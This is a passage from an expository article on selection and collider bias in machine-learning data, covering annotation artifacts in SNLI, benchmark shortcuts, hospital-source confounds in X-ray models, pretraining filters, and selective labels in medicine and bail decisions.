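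| Discard probability r | Kept with label 1 | Kept with label 0 | P(y=1 given x) | Selection factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 0.556 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 0.909 | 10 |

The last column comes from the formula for the odds ratio in selected data. Cases with x and label 0 have a selection probability of 1 − r relative to the other three kinds, so the selection factor is 1/(1 − r). The feature and the label are independent in the population, but both affect whether the annotator keeps a case, so S is a collider and the odds ratio of 1/(1 − r) in the dataset is collider bias.

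As with any collider bias, more data from the same annotators does not reduce the skew, but only makes it easier to detect. With r = 0.2, the share of 0.556 can be hard to distinguish from an even split among 100 cases that contain the word, but not among 10,000. Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets will contain more words with a detectable link to a label. The links are no stronger than in a small dataset, but with more data a model can learn even the weak ones reliably.

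Using more annotators helps if their biases are unrelated. Suppose 100 annotators each draw 100 cases with x and label 1 and 100 with x and label 0, and only one of them discards label-0 cases, with r = 0.9. The share of label 1 is 90.9% in that annotator's data, but 10,000 out of 19,910, or 50.2%, in the pooled data. Biases in opposite directions also cancel out. But if all 100 annotators discard at the same rate, the pooled share is 90.9%, and adding more annotators like them does not change that. Gardner and colleagues mention that annotators might share habits because of societal biases, common patterns of word use, or instructions that they all read. SNLI's workers, about 2,500 in total, all read the same sample captions.

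### When the label comes first

Gardner and colleagues say that their model approximates the outcome of human bias and is not meant to describe the psychology. This matters for SNLI because workers received the label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it. Suppose a worker uses "nobody" in 3% of the false captions and in none of the others. Every caption enters the dataset, so S depends on neither the wording nor the label, and no collider is involved. The word still predicts contradiction perfectly, because the request for a false caption caused the worker to write it.

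A model in which workers discard captions can reproduce the same numbers, but it is implausible. With three equally common labels, workers would have had to discard about 93% of their true and neutral captions containing "sleeping" for 88% of the remaining captions with that word to be contradictions. It seems more likely that few workers thought of writing such captions. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) suggests selection bias as a possible source of the patterns, which is right only in a loose sense of "selection".

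If annotators discard cases, a researcher can ask them to stop, or keep the discarded cases and add them back. If annotators write examples to order, there are no discarded cases to recover, so the researcher has to change the request or the instructions. In that case the population is also harder to define. The link between "sleeping" and contradiction is real among captions written under these instructions, but there is no reason to expect it among all pairs of sentences a system might have to compare.

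Sometimes both descriptions fit. A VQA worker who sees a picture of a clock tower chooses one of many possible questions, but the picture also suggested it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the direction of causation is often debatable for text, because a writer may have the label in mind while writing, or an annotator may have to read the text to find the label.

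If writing to order is the main source of SNLI's artifacts, datasets in which people only judged existing sentence pairs should have fewer. Poliak and colleagues tested five of these. On three, the hypothesis-only model did no better than always giving the most common label, and on the other two it did 5 to 7 percentage points better, compared with 35 points on SNLI. However, they tested only two datasets with hypotheses written by annotators, and they did not find a consistent pattern across construction methods. On one dataset that software had generated from existing annotations, the model scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label. Some of its hypotheses stated that a participant in an event was sentient, and the model could often guess the label because experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is a regularity in the world rather than one the annotators introduced.

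### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues take a stricter view, in which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label, so that P(y=1 | x) is one half for every feature x. They argue that understanding language is such a task, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine.

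Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" correlates with positive ratings in real reviews, and that this is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. But they argue that the correlation reflects how often people use the word in praise. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can also appear in a negative review, so a test of understanding should not reward a system for ignoring the rest of the sentence. They also found that models give weight to single words. They gave one-word inputs to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. For the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to entailment, it rated entailment 14.7 percentage points more likely on average than for the 50 with the weakest. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in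 a sentence.

Eisenstein replies with a toy grammar in which such correlations arise without any biased annotator. Each sentence consists of a food, "was" or "was not" (or an equivalent), and an adjective, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". Half the sentences are positive. The grammar has three parameters.

The first parameter, α, links the food to the sentiment. A fraction (1 + α)/2 of the sentences about pizza are positive, compared with (1 − α)/2 of those about sushi. If α is 0.4, 70% of pizza sentences and 30% of sushi sentences are positive. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence never changes its sentiment. Eisenstein regards this as a spurious correlation in the usual sense, and it would probably not hold among reviewers with other tastes.

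The other two numbers describe how people use negation. β₊ is the share of positive sentences that use "was" with a positive adjective ("was delicious") instead of "was not" with a negative one ("was not disappointing"). β₋ is the share of negative sentences that use "was" with a negative adjective ("was disappointing") instead of "was not" with a positive one ("was not delicious"). The table shows how often a sentence is positive, given only one of its parts.

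| β₊ | β₋ | Positive, among sentences with "was not" | Positive, among sentences with a positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Only the last row, where people say "was not disappointing" exactly as often as "was delicious", satisfies Gardner's condition for both parts of the sentence. Eisenstein argues that departing from this balance is not bias in any reasonable sense. The more rules a grammar has, the more such balances must hold at once, so real language will almost never meet the condition.

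The last row also shows that a word can matter without being correlated with the label. Adding "not" to one of those sentences still reverses its sentiment. Eisenstein considers a correlation worth removing if the label has *counterfactual invariance* to the feature, meaning that changing the feature would not change the label. This is true of "pizza" but not of "delicious". Applying this test requires subject knowledge, because the correlations alone cannot distinguish the two words.

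Much of the disagreement is about the word "spurious". Gardner and colleagues use it for anything that lets a system succeed without combining words, and Eisenstein uses it for links that have no causal basis and are likely to break. Eisenstein's criterion does not settle the SNLI case. Changing "The man is sleeping" to "The man is running" may well change the label, so "sleeping" is not invariant, even though its strong link to contradiction comes from the workers' habits. Eisenstein acknowledges a similar difficulty with negation, where neither criterion gives a reason to treat "was not" differently from the adjective.

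### Model-written data and recent benchmarks

Developers now often use language models in place of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A classifier given only the hypotheses was 86% to 96% accurate on the model-written datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. Classifiers limited to ten words exceeded 60% on each model-written dataset, but the one for human-written SNLI barely beat always guessing the most common label. To check the labels, Proebsting and Poliak reviewed 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 93% of SNLI's, 90% of Llama 2's and 84% of Mistral 7B's.

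Under the discarding model, we would expect this when a single annotator writes the entire dataset. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 training pairs. Mixing several models would probably help only partly, because they share habits. A classifier trained on human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. Better procedures and newer models may do better, since the experiment used one prompt, no filtering and models from 2023. Some of the giveaway words also came from the example in the prompt.

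In multiple-choice tests, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only classifier is a model that sees the answer options but not the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, this way. It got 39% on MMLU, a widely used test that includes questions from human exams, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which extends MMLU to ten options per question with extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, it got 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, it got 61%. The rise fits the SNLI results, although a model that sees the question may not use these cues.

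A model can score well on part of the input because of what it already knows, rather than because of an artifact in the dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied tests that ask questions about images. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without seeing the images. Training another language model on the text of some MMMU questions improved its score on the rest only a little, so GPT-4o's success probably came from knowledge it already had. The same training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning built from templates, in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, draws a similar distinction. Models scored much higher on questions that they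 could also answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on questions in which the toolkit had detected a shortcut.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by using a classifier whose only inputs were six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. They report the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On HaluEval QA, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, the probability was 0.973, largely because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. It was 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs medical conclusions with model-written false ones, and close to 0.5 on two older benchmarks, BoolQ and PIQA.

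The same classifier picked out 68.9% of the answers correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, mostly by counting negations. Namjoo and colleagues advise caution about this result. The questions concern popular misconceptions, which true answers often deny, so some of the link between negation and truth would remain even with carefully written answers.

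## When sources are merged or filtered

Annotators shape a dataset one example at a time, but people who assemble datasets from existing collections decide on thousands or billions of examples at once, for instance when they combine archives from different places or keep only documents with a high quality score. Even a developer who uses everything available is limited to what people chose to write down.

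### Positive cases from one place, negative cases from another

Suppose two hospitals see a disease equally often. To train a model to recognise it on X-rays, a developer takes 1,000 sick patients from hospital A, which has a special collection of them, and 1,000 healthy patients from hospital B, which has a large general archive. Healthy patients from A and sick patients from B have no chance of entering the dataset, so the selection factor is infinite and the hospital perfectly predicts the disease in the dataset. The model can use this without being given the hospital's name, because scanners, file formats and left and right markers leave traces in the image.

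Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a neural network can gain from such traces. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

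Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two systems apart. Giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital system correctly classified more than 99.9% of the images from each. Most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own for it to identify the source.

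Some of the difference between the hospitals was real, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to radiology. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. To isolate the effect of the mix, Zech and colleagues drew five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every dataset, but the share of pneumonia cases from each system varied.

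| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In this experiment the researchers chose patients by both hospital and diagnosis, so they controlled the correlation between the two. In the first row, the odds of pneumonia are about 110 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH, and ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.76. Uneven pneumonia rates made the network look better on the hospital systems it was trained on and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

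The problem can also occur within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

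During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built datasets much like the one in the two-hospital example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced the approach with 408 positive X-rays from a public collection of journal figures and web images, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH archive. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from these sources but 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They then trained on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region but from different repositories and periods. The AUC was 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset.

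The researchers considered other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better on outside data. The journal figures might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish X-rays, whose labels came from laboratory tests, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it as much.

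DeGrave and colleagues call this confounding, but here it counts as selection because developers linked source to disease when they chose which data to combine. Reweighting cannot repair the dataset because it contains no negative cases from the source that supplied the positive ones. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each institution should supply both positive and negative cases. They had also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from either dataset, so a model could use sex as a shortcut and still do fairly well on an external test.

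*Training certified detectors to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) later reported the same kind of flaw in other data. It tested several COVID-19 datasets with detectors for specific shortcuts. Image sharpness and contrast helped to separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early dataset from the computer science community, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts. A model's performance can also drop for reasons other than merging. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two datasets from the same institution that covered different periods.

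### A threshold on a sum of scores

Developers of language models often score documents for quality and keep those with the highest scores. Suppose the score is X + Y, where X measures how well written a document is and Y measures how informative it is. Among all documents, X and Y are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The filter keeps a document if X + Y exceeds a threshold.

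The effect is easiest to calculate by rotating the axes, replacing X and Y by their sum and difference:

U = (X + Y)/√2 and V = (X − Y)/√2

Both have variance 1, and their covariance is (Var X − Var Y)/2 = 0. For normally distributed variables like these, zero covariance implies independence. The filter looks only at U, so it leaves the distribution of V unchanged, with a variance of 1. It cuts off the lower part of U, which reduces the variance of U to some smaller number v. Rotating back gives X = (U + V)/√2 and Y = (U − V)/√2, so among the documents kept:

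Var X = Var Y = (v + 1)/2

Cov(X, Y) = (v − 1)/2

correlation = (v − 1)/(v + 1)

Since v is below 1, the correlation is negative. On a scatter plot, the documents form a round cloud before filtering. The filter narrows the cloud along the direction of the sum but doesn't change its width along the direction of the difference.

If U is standard normal and the filter keeps only documents with U above a, the variance of U among the kept documents is v = 1 + aλ − λ², where λ is their average U. If the filter keeps the top half, a is 0 and λ is about 0.798, so v is about 1 − 0.637 = 0.363.

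| Share of documents kept | Remaining variance of the sum (v) | Correlation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.712 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.363 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 0.169 | −0.71 |
| 1% | 0.097 | −0.82 |

If X and Y have a positive correlation ρ in the population, the variances of their sum and difference are proportional to 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Keeping only the top tenth by sum reduces the variance of the sum to 0.169 times its original value and doesn't change the variance of the difference. If ρ is 0.71, the two variances are then equal, and the scores appear uncorrelated among the documents kept, as the two halves of the SAT did at one of the cutoffs in Downey's example.

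The effect is weaker when the total combines many scores. With k independent scores, the correlation between any two becomes (v − 1)/(v + k − 1), which is only −0.09 for ten scores if the filter keeps the top tenth. A developer can avoid the effect by giving each score its own threshold. Keeping documents that are in the top 32% for writing and the top 32% for information retains about a tenth of them and leaves the scores independent, because passing one test doesn't change a document's chance of passing the other.

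Repeated selection can eliminate variation entirely. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse models that train on their own filtered output over many generations. The filter keeps the outputs closest to a target, which might reflect a single hospital's patients. For normally distributed data and under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero, even if each generation also trains on all the earlier data. Without the filter, keeping the earlier data prevents this. Their filter reduces variation in every direction because it selects outputs close to a point, whereas a threshold on a sum does not change the variation in the difference between the scores.

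### Who and what gets written down

Roughly equal numbers of girls and boys are born each year, so a person's birth date gives almost no information about gender. Among people with a Wikipedia biography, however, birth date and gender are correlated. Suppose 10 in 10,000 men born in 1850 have a biography, compared with 1 in 10,000 women, and the figures for people born in 1950 are 10 and 5. Women then make up 9% of the biographies in the earlier group and 33% in the later one. The correlation arises because women's chances of having a biography rose relative to men's.

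*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) proposes a causal graph for this. In the graph, a person's access to resources depends on gender and on date or place. Access in turn affects selection (S), because it helps people achieve the prominence that a biography requires. Access is therefore a collider, and selecting on its effect S links gender with date and place. The probability of a pronoun given the text is not recoverable under this graph, because gender influences both the pronoun and selection.

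McMilin looked for the correlation in BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that learned by filling in blanks in text, including Wikipedia. The test sentences mentioned only that a person existed at some time or place, such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953" or "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". They combined two templates, several forms of "to be" or "become" and six life stages from "a child" to "all grown up". McMilin left out old age because women outnumber men among the elderly in many places. For each date or place, McMilin totaled the probability of male or female words among the model's five most likely answers and averaged the totals over 36 sentences. A follow-up, McMilin's *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), used 60 sentences and added smaller versions of both models.

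In the first experiments, female pronouns became more likely as the year advanced from 1801 to 2011. The correlation between their probability and the year's position in the list was 0.83 for the large version of BERT and 0.76 for the large version of RoBERTa. Male pronouns became only slightly less likely (correlations of −0.12 and −0.29), so much of the gain came from other answers becoming less likely. For places, McMilin used the bottom ten and top ten countries in a ranking of gender equality, from Afghanistan to Iceland. Across the 20 countries, BERT's fitted line rises by about 7 percentage points for female pronouns and falls by about 11 for male ones. RoBERTa's rises and falls by about 5 points.

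In the follow-up, McMilin found that the large RoBERTa relied on the date only when nothing else in the sentence determined the pronoun's gender. McMilin added a year to the start of sentences such as "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", where the blank refers to the doctor. The probability of a female pronoun differed by 14 percentage points between the earliest and latest years. When the sentence ended with "would be at risk without the vaccination", so that the blank referred to the man, the difference was 0.1 points.

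The correlation showed no clear trend with model size. The comparison covered only two sizes each of two models, all far smaller than current ones, so it is weak evidence of how scale affects the correlation today.

The results fit the graph but do not establish it. McMilin drew the graph from intuition and background knowledge, and testing the finished models can show that they link gender with dates but not why. English writers long used "he" for a person of unspecified gender, so models could have learned to associate "he" with early dates from older or historical text even if biographies covered women and men equally. The assumption that places are neutral is also imperfect, since Saudi Arabia, one of the countries on the list, has many more men than women because of migrant labour. Models that McMilin trained further on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies showed an even stronger link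 between date and gender (0.93). This supports the idea that biographies contain the correlation, but it does not show how much of the original models' behaviour came from biographies.

McMilin also tried a partial control with names of Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. The correlation for female pronouns was 0.34 in RoBERTa and 0.05 in BERT. The selection account predicts this difference, but many forum names refer to subjects that interest men and women unequally, and McMilin called for more robust testing.

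Selection also operates on facts and events. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. People breathe constantly, but writers rarely mention it because they tend to leave out what readers would assume anyway. Suppose 90% of the bananas people see are yellow and 10% are green, and writers mention the colour of 1 in 1,000 yellow bananas and 1 in 50 green ones. For every 100,000 bananas seen, writers will mention 90 yellow ones and 200 green ones, so 69% of the bananas with a stated colour will be green. Whether a colour gets into the text depends on both the object and the colour, which makes S a collider. Reporting bias could also contribute to McMilin's results, if writers in some periods were more likely to mention a person's gender when it was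 unexpected.

### Filters for pretraining text

Language models first train on a very large body of text, which developers usually filter to remove low-quality or harmful content. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that this filtering can introduce selection bias. For example, a filter for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect.

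Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how seven filters affect mentions of people. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people. The table gives the share of mentions that five of these filters remove. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

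| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of banned words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of hate speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

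The filters for harmful content affected women most, and Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters make women more underrepresented. The overall change is small, however. Women's share of mentions falls from 21.5% before filtering to 21.2% after applying the Shutterstock list, which removes more than any other harm filter. The filter based on similarity to pages linked on Reddit raises their share to 24.7%, but it is poor at removing harmful content, keeping 69% of the sentences that the other filters flagged.

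The harm filters have a larger effect on which women remain. The most common occupation of Western women in the flagged sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the whole sample. Removing these sentences weakens a correlation between gender and occupation that exists on the web. This distorts the text relative to the web, but the web probably mentions pornographic actors far more often than their share of all women would suggest. Whether the filter adds or removes a bias therefore depends on which population the developer wants the data to represent.

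A filter can also affect what a model learns to predict. A language model predicts the next word from the text so far. If that text determines whether a document survives the filter, the filter changes only the mix of inputs. A filter that keeps only English comes close to this, because a few words usually reveal the language. But a list of banned words can remove a document because of words that come later. Suppose 1,000 documents start with the same sentence, and the same banned word comes next in 100 of them. The filter removes those 100, so the model learns that the word never follows that sentence.

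Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, suggest that language models cope well with a changed mix of inputs but not with a changed relation between input and output. In one experiment, they added documents with their words in random order to a sample of ordinary web text. A model with 330 million parameters that trained for long enough predicted ordinary text better with these additions, because the model can still learn from scrambled documents which words occur together. But the advantage disappeared for the first word of a document, where no preceding text reveals whether the document is scrambled, so the additions change the relation the model has to learn. After a few words, a large model can tell scrambled documents from ordinary ones.

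The same distinction explains when filtering helps a model answer a question correctly. Suppose 1,000 web pages address a question and 900 of them give the right answer. If a filter keeps half of the right pages and half of the wrong ones, 90% of the remaining pages are still right. If it keeps half of the right pages and a tenth of the wrong ones, the share rises to 450 out of 460, or 98%. But if the right answers appear mostly in informal forum posts that the filter scores poorly, it might keep a tenth of the right pages and half of the wrong ones, and the share would fall to 90 out of 140, or 64%. In all three cases, the odds formula for selected data applies, and filtering divides the odds that a page is right by r, the proportion of wrong pages kept divided by the proportion of right pages kept.

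Mohri and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for a simplified model that answers according to the most similar training examples. Filtering improves its answers only if r is below 1, and helps little if nearly all the pages are already right. They searched for web pages relevant to MMLU test questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was higher in the other three subjects. The check was brief and relied on rare keywords, so it does not show that right pages also outnumber wrong ones on contested topics.

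Their main experiments compared a sample of 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl with filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, but smaller models did better with most of the filters. Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that skipping the filters would start to give better results at around 10³⁰ computing operations. The largest pretraining runs in the estimates they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶.

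Filters help developers who have more text than they can train on. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. The models did significantly better on eight tasks when a filter chose the tokens than when the researchers drew them at random.

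## When labels exist only for tested cases

Filtering removes web pages from the training data entirely, but many other datasets keep every case and have labels only for the cases someone decided to test. A hospital may have heart recordings from everyone who came in with chest pain, but know for certain whether arteries were blocked only in the patients it sent for an invasive test. These are called *selective labels*. The selection variable S is 1 for labeled cases and 0 for the rest.

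Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use bail decisions to explain the problem. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so a model trained on the outcomes learns only from people whom a judge considered safe enough to release. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, list studies with the same structure in lending, hiring, child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation. Testing a new system has the same problem as training it because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data come from the decisions that the system's developers hope to improve.

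### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long called a version of this problem *verification bias*. It arises when doctors use a cheap test to decide who gets the definitive one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA exceeds some threshold, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

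Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have a disease, and a cheap test is positive for 60 of these 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy people. Its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 90%. Doctors send all 150 people with a positive result for the definitive test, but only a tenth of the 850 with a negative result, 4 of them sick and 81 healthy. A researcher who counts only people with a definitive result will calculate a sensitivity of 60 out of 64, or 94%, and a specificity of 81 out of 171, or 47%.

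*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. To reduce it, Froelicher, Lehmann and colleagues recruited 814 patients with chest pain who agreed in advance to both an exercise test and the definitive examination of their arteries (*The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias*, 1998). The exercise test had a lower sensitivity than in previous studies, 45%, and a higher specificity, 85%. Both differences are in the direction the example predicts.

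In the example, only the result of the cheap test influenced who got the definitive one, and that result is on record. The disease rate among the negatives doctors checked, 4 out of 85, therefore applies to all 850 negatives. It implies 40 missed cases and a sensitivity of 60 out of 100, which is correct. But this correction relies on only four sick people. If doctors had happened to find five among the 85, the estimate would be 55%, and with three it would be 67%.

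### What the decision-maker knew

Doctors and judges usually act on more information than the records contain. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) trained a model on the results of heart attack tests from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital, where doctors tested only about 3% of visits. The held-out data contained 266 positive tests. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would produce another 2,738 positives, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible. The doctors had information that was missing from the model's data, such as how a patient looked and what the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, showed. When the researchers added the ECG for the patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for all of the highest-risk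 untested patients.

If unrecorded information like this influences who gets a label, the data are compatible with many values for a system's true performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds on performance in this case for particular measures of error. It obtains exact values only by assuming that the recorded features account for which labels are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

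Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the difficulty with *contraction*, a method that compares judges. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges, and one judge releases 900 while the other releases 700. The researcher has the model pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are on record, so the researcher can compare them with the outcomes of the 700 whom the stricter judge released. Random assignment makes the comparison fair even though both judges saw things that are not in the data. However, contraction evaluates the model in combination with the lenient judge, who had already detained 100 people, and it cannot show what would happen if the model released more than 90% of defendants.

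### Who got a COVID-19 test

Selective labels also distort research into causes. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, describe a simplified version of British testing in early 2020, when only frontline health workers and people ill enough for hospital could get a test. Suppose that 10% of infected health workers became severely ill, compared with 5% of other infected people. With 1,000 infected health workers and 20,000 other infected people, testing would find 1,000 health workers, 100 of them severely ill, and 1,000 other people, all severely ill. Health work would seem to protect strongly against severe disease, although in this example it doubles the risk. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early studies gave this impression.

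Real testing depended on much more than occupation. Griffith and colleagues looked at UK Biobank, a research database in which 1,410 of 486,967 participants had COVID-19 test data at the time. Of the 2,556 characteristics they checked, 811 were associated with having had a test, including frailty, medication, air pollution and diet. Any of these could be correlated with infection among those tested purely because of selection.

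Users of a symptom-tracking app reported their medication. Those on ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, were about twice as likely as other users to report symptoms of COVID-19, after adjustment for age and several illnesses. Among users who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective. The study's researchers calculated that selection alone could have produced this apparent protection.

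A model that predicts test results can still be useful for people who get tested. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model developed in London would work well in the north-east of England if the same factors determined who got tested in both places, but would do worse at predicting infection in untested people.

### Scores on the labelled cases

Researchers usually measure such models by their AUC, which depends on how often a sick patient scores above a healthy one. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients in the wrong order, and reversing its ranking would turn an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are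 too high.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model that predicted every patient's exact risk and had an AUC of 0.84 in the whole population. The same model's AUC among labelled cases was 0.68 when labels existed mostly for patients whose risk was close to 50%, and 0.91 when they existed mostly for clear-cut cases.

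A model can cause this problem itself. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict the results of routine lab tests, so that a hospital could advise doctors to skip the ones with predictable results. In their simulated deployment, doctors stopped ordering those tests, so the easy cases no longer had labels. The AUC on the remaining cases fell by up to 20%, enough that a hospital might scrap a tool that was working as intended.

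### Disease that the ECG cannot show

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that selective labels can cause a model to rank patients backwards, in addition to distorting measurements. The paper studies acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Confirming ACS requires catheterisation, in which doctors thread an instrument into the coronary arteries and look for a blockage on X-ray. The procedure is costly and carries risks, so doctors do it only for selected patients. They choose these patients based partly on the ECG and partly on symptoms and blood tests, which a model trained on ECGs does not receive.

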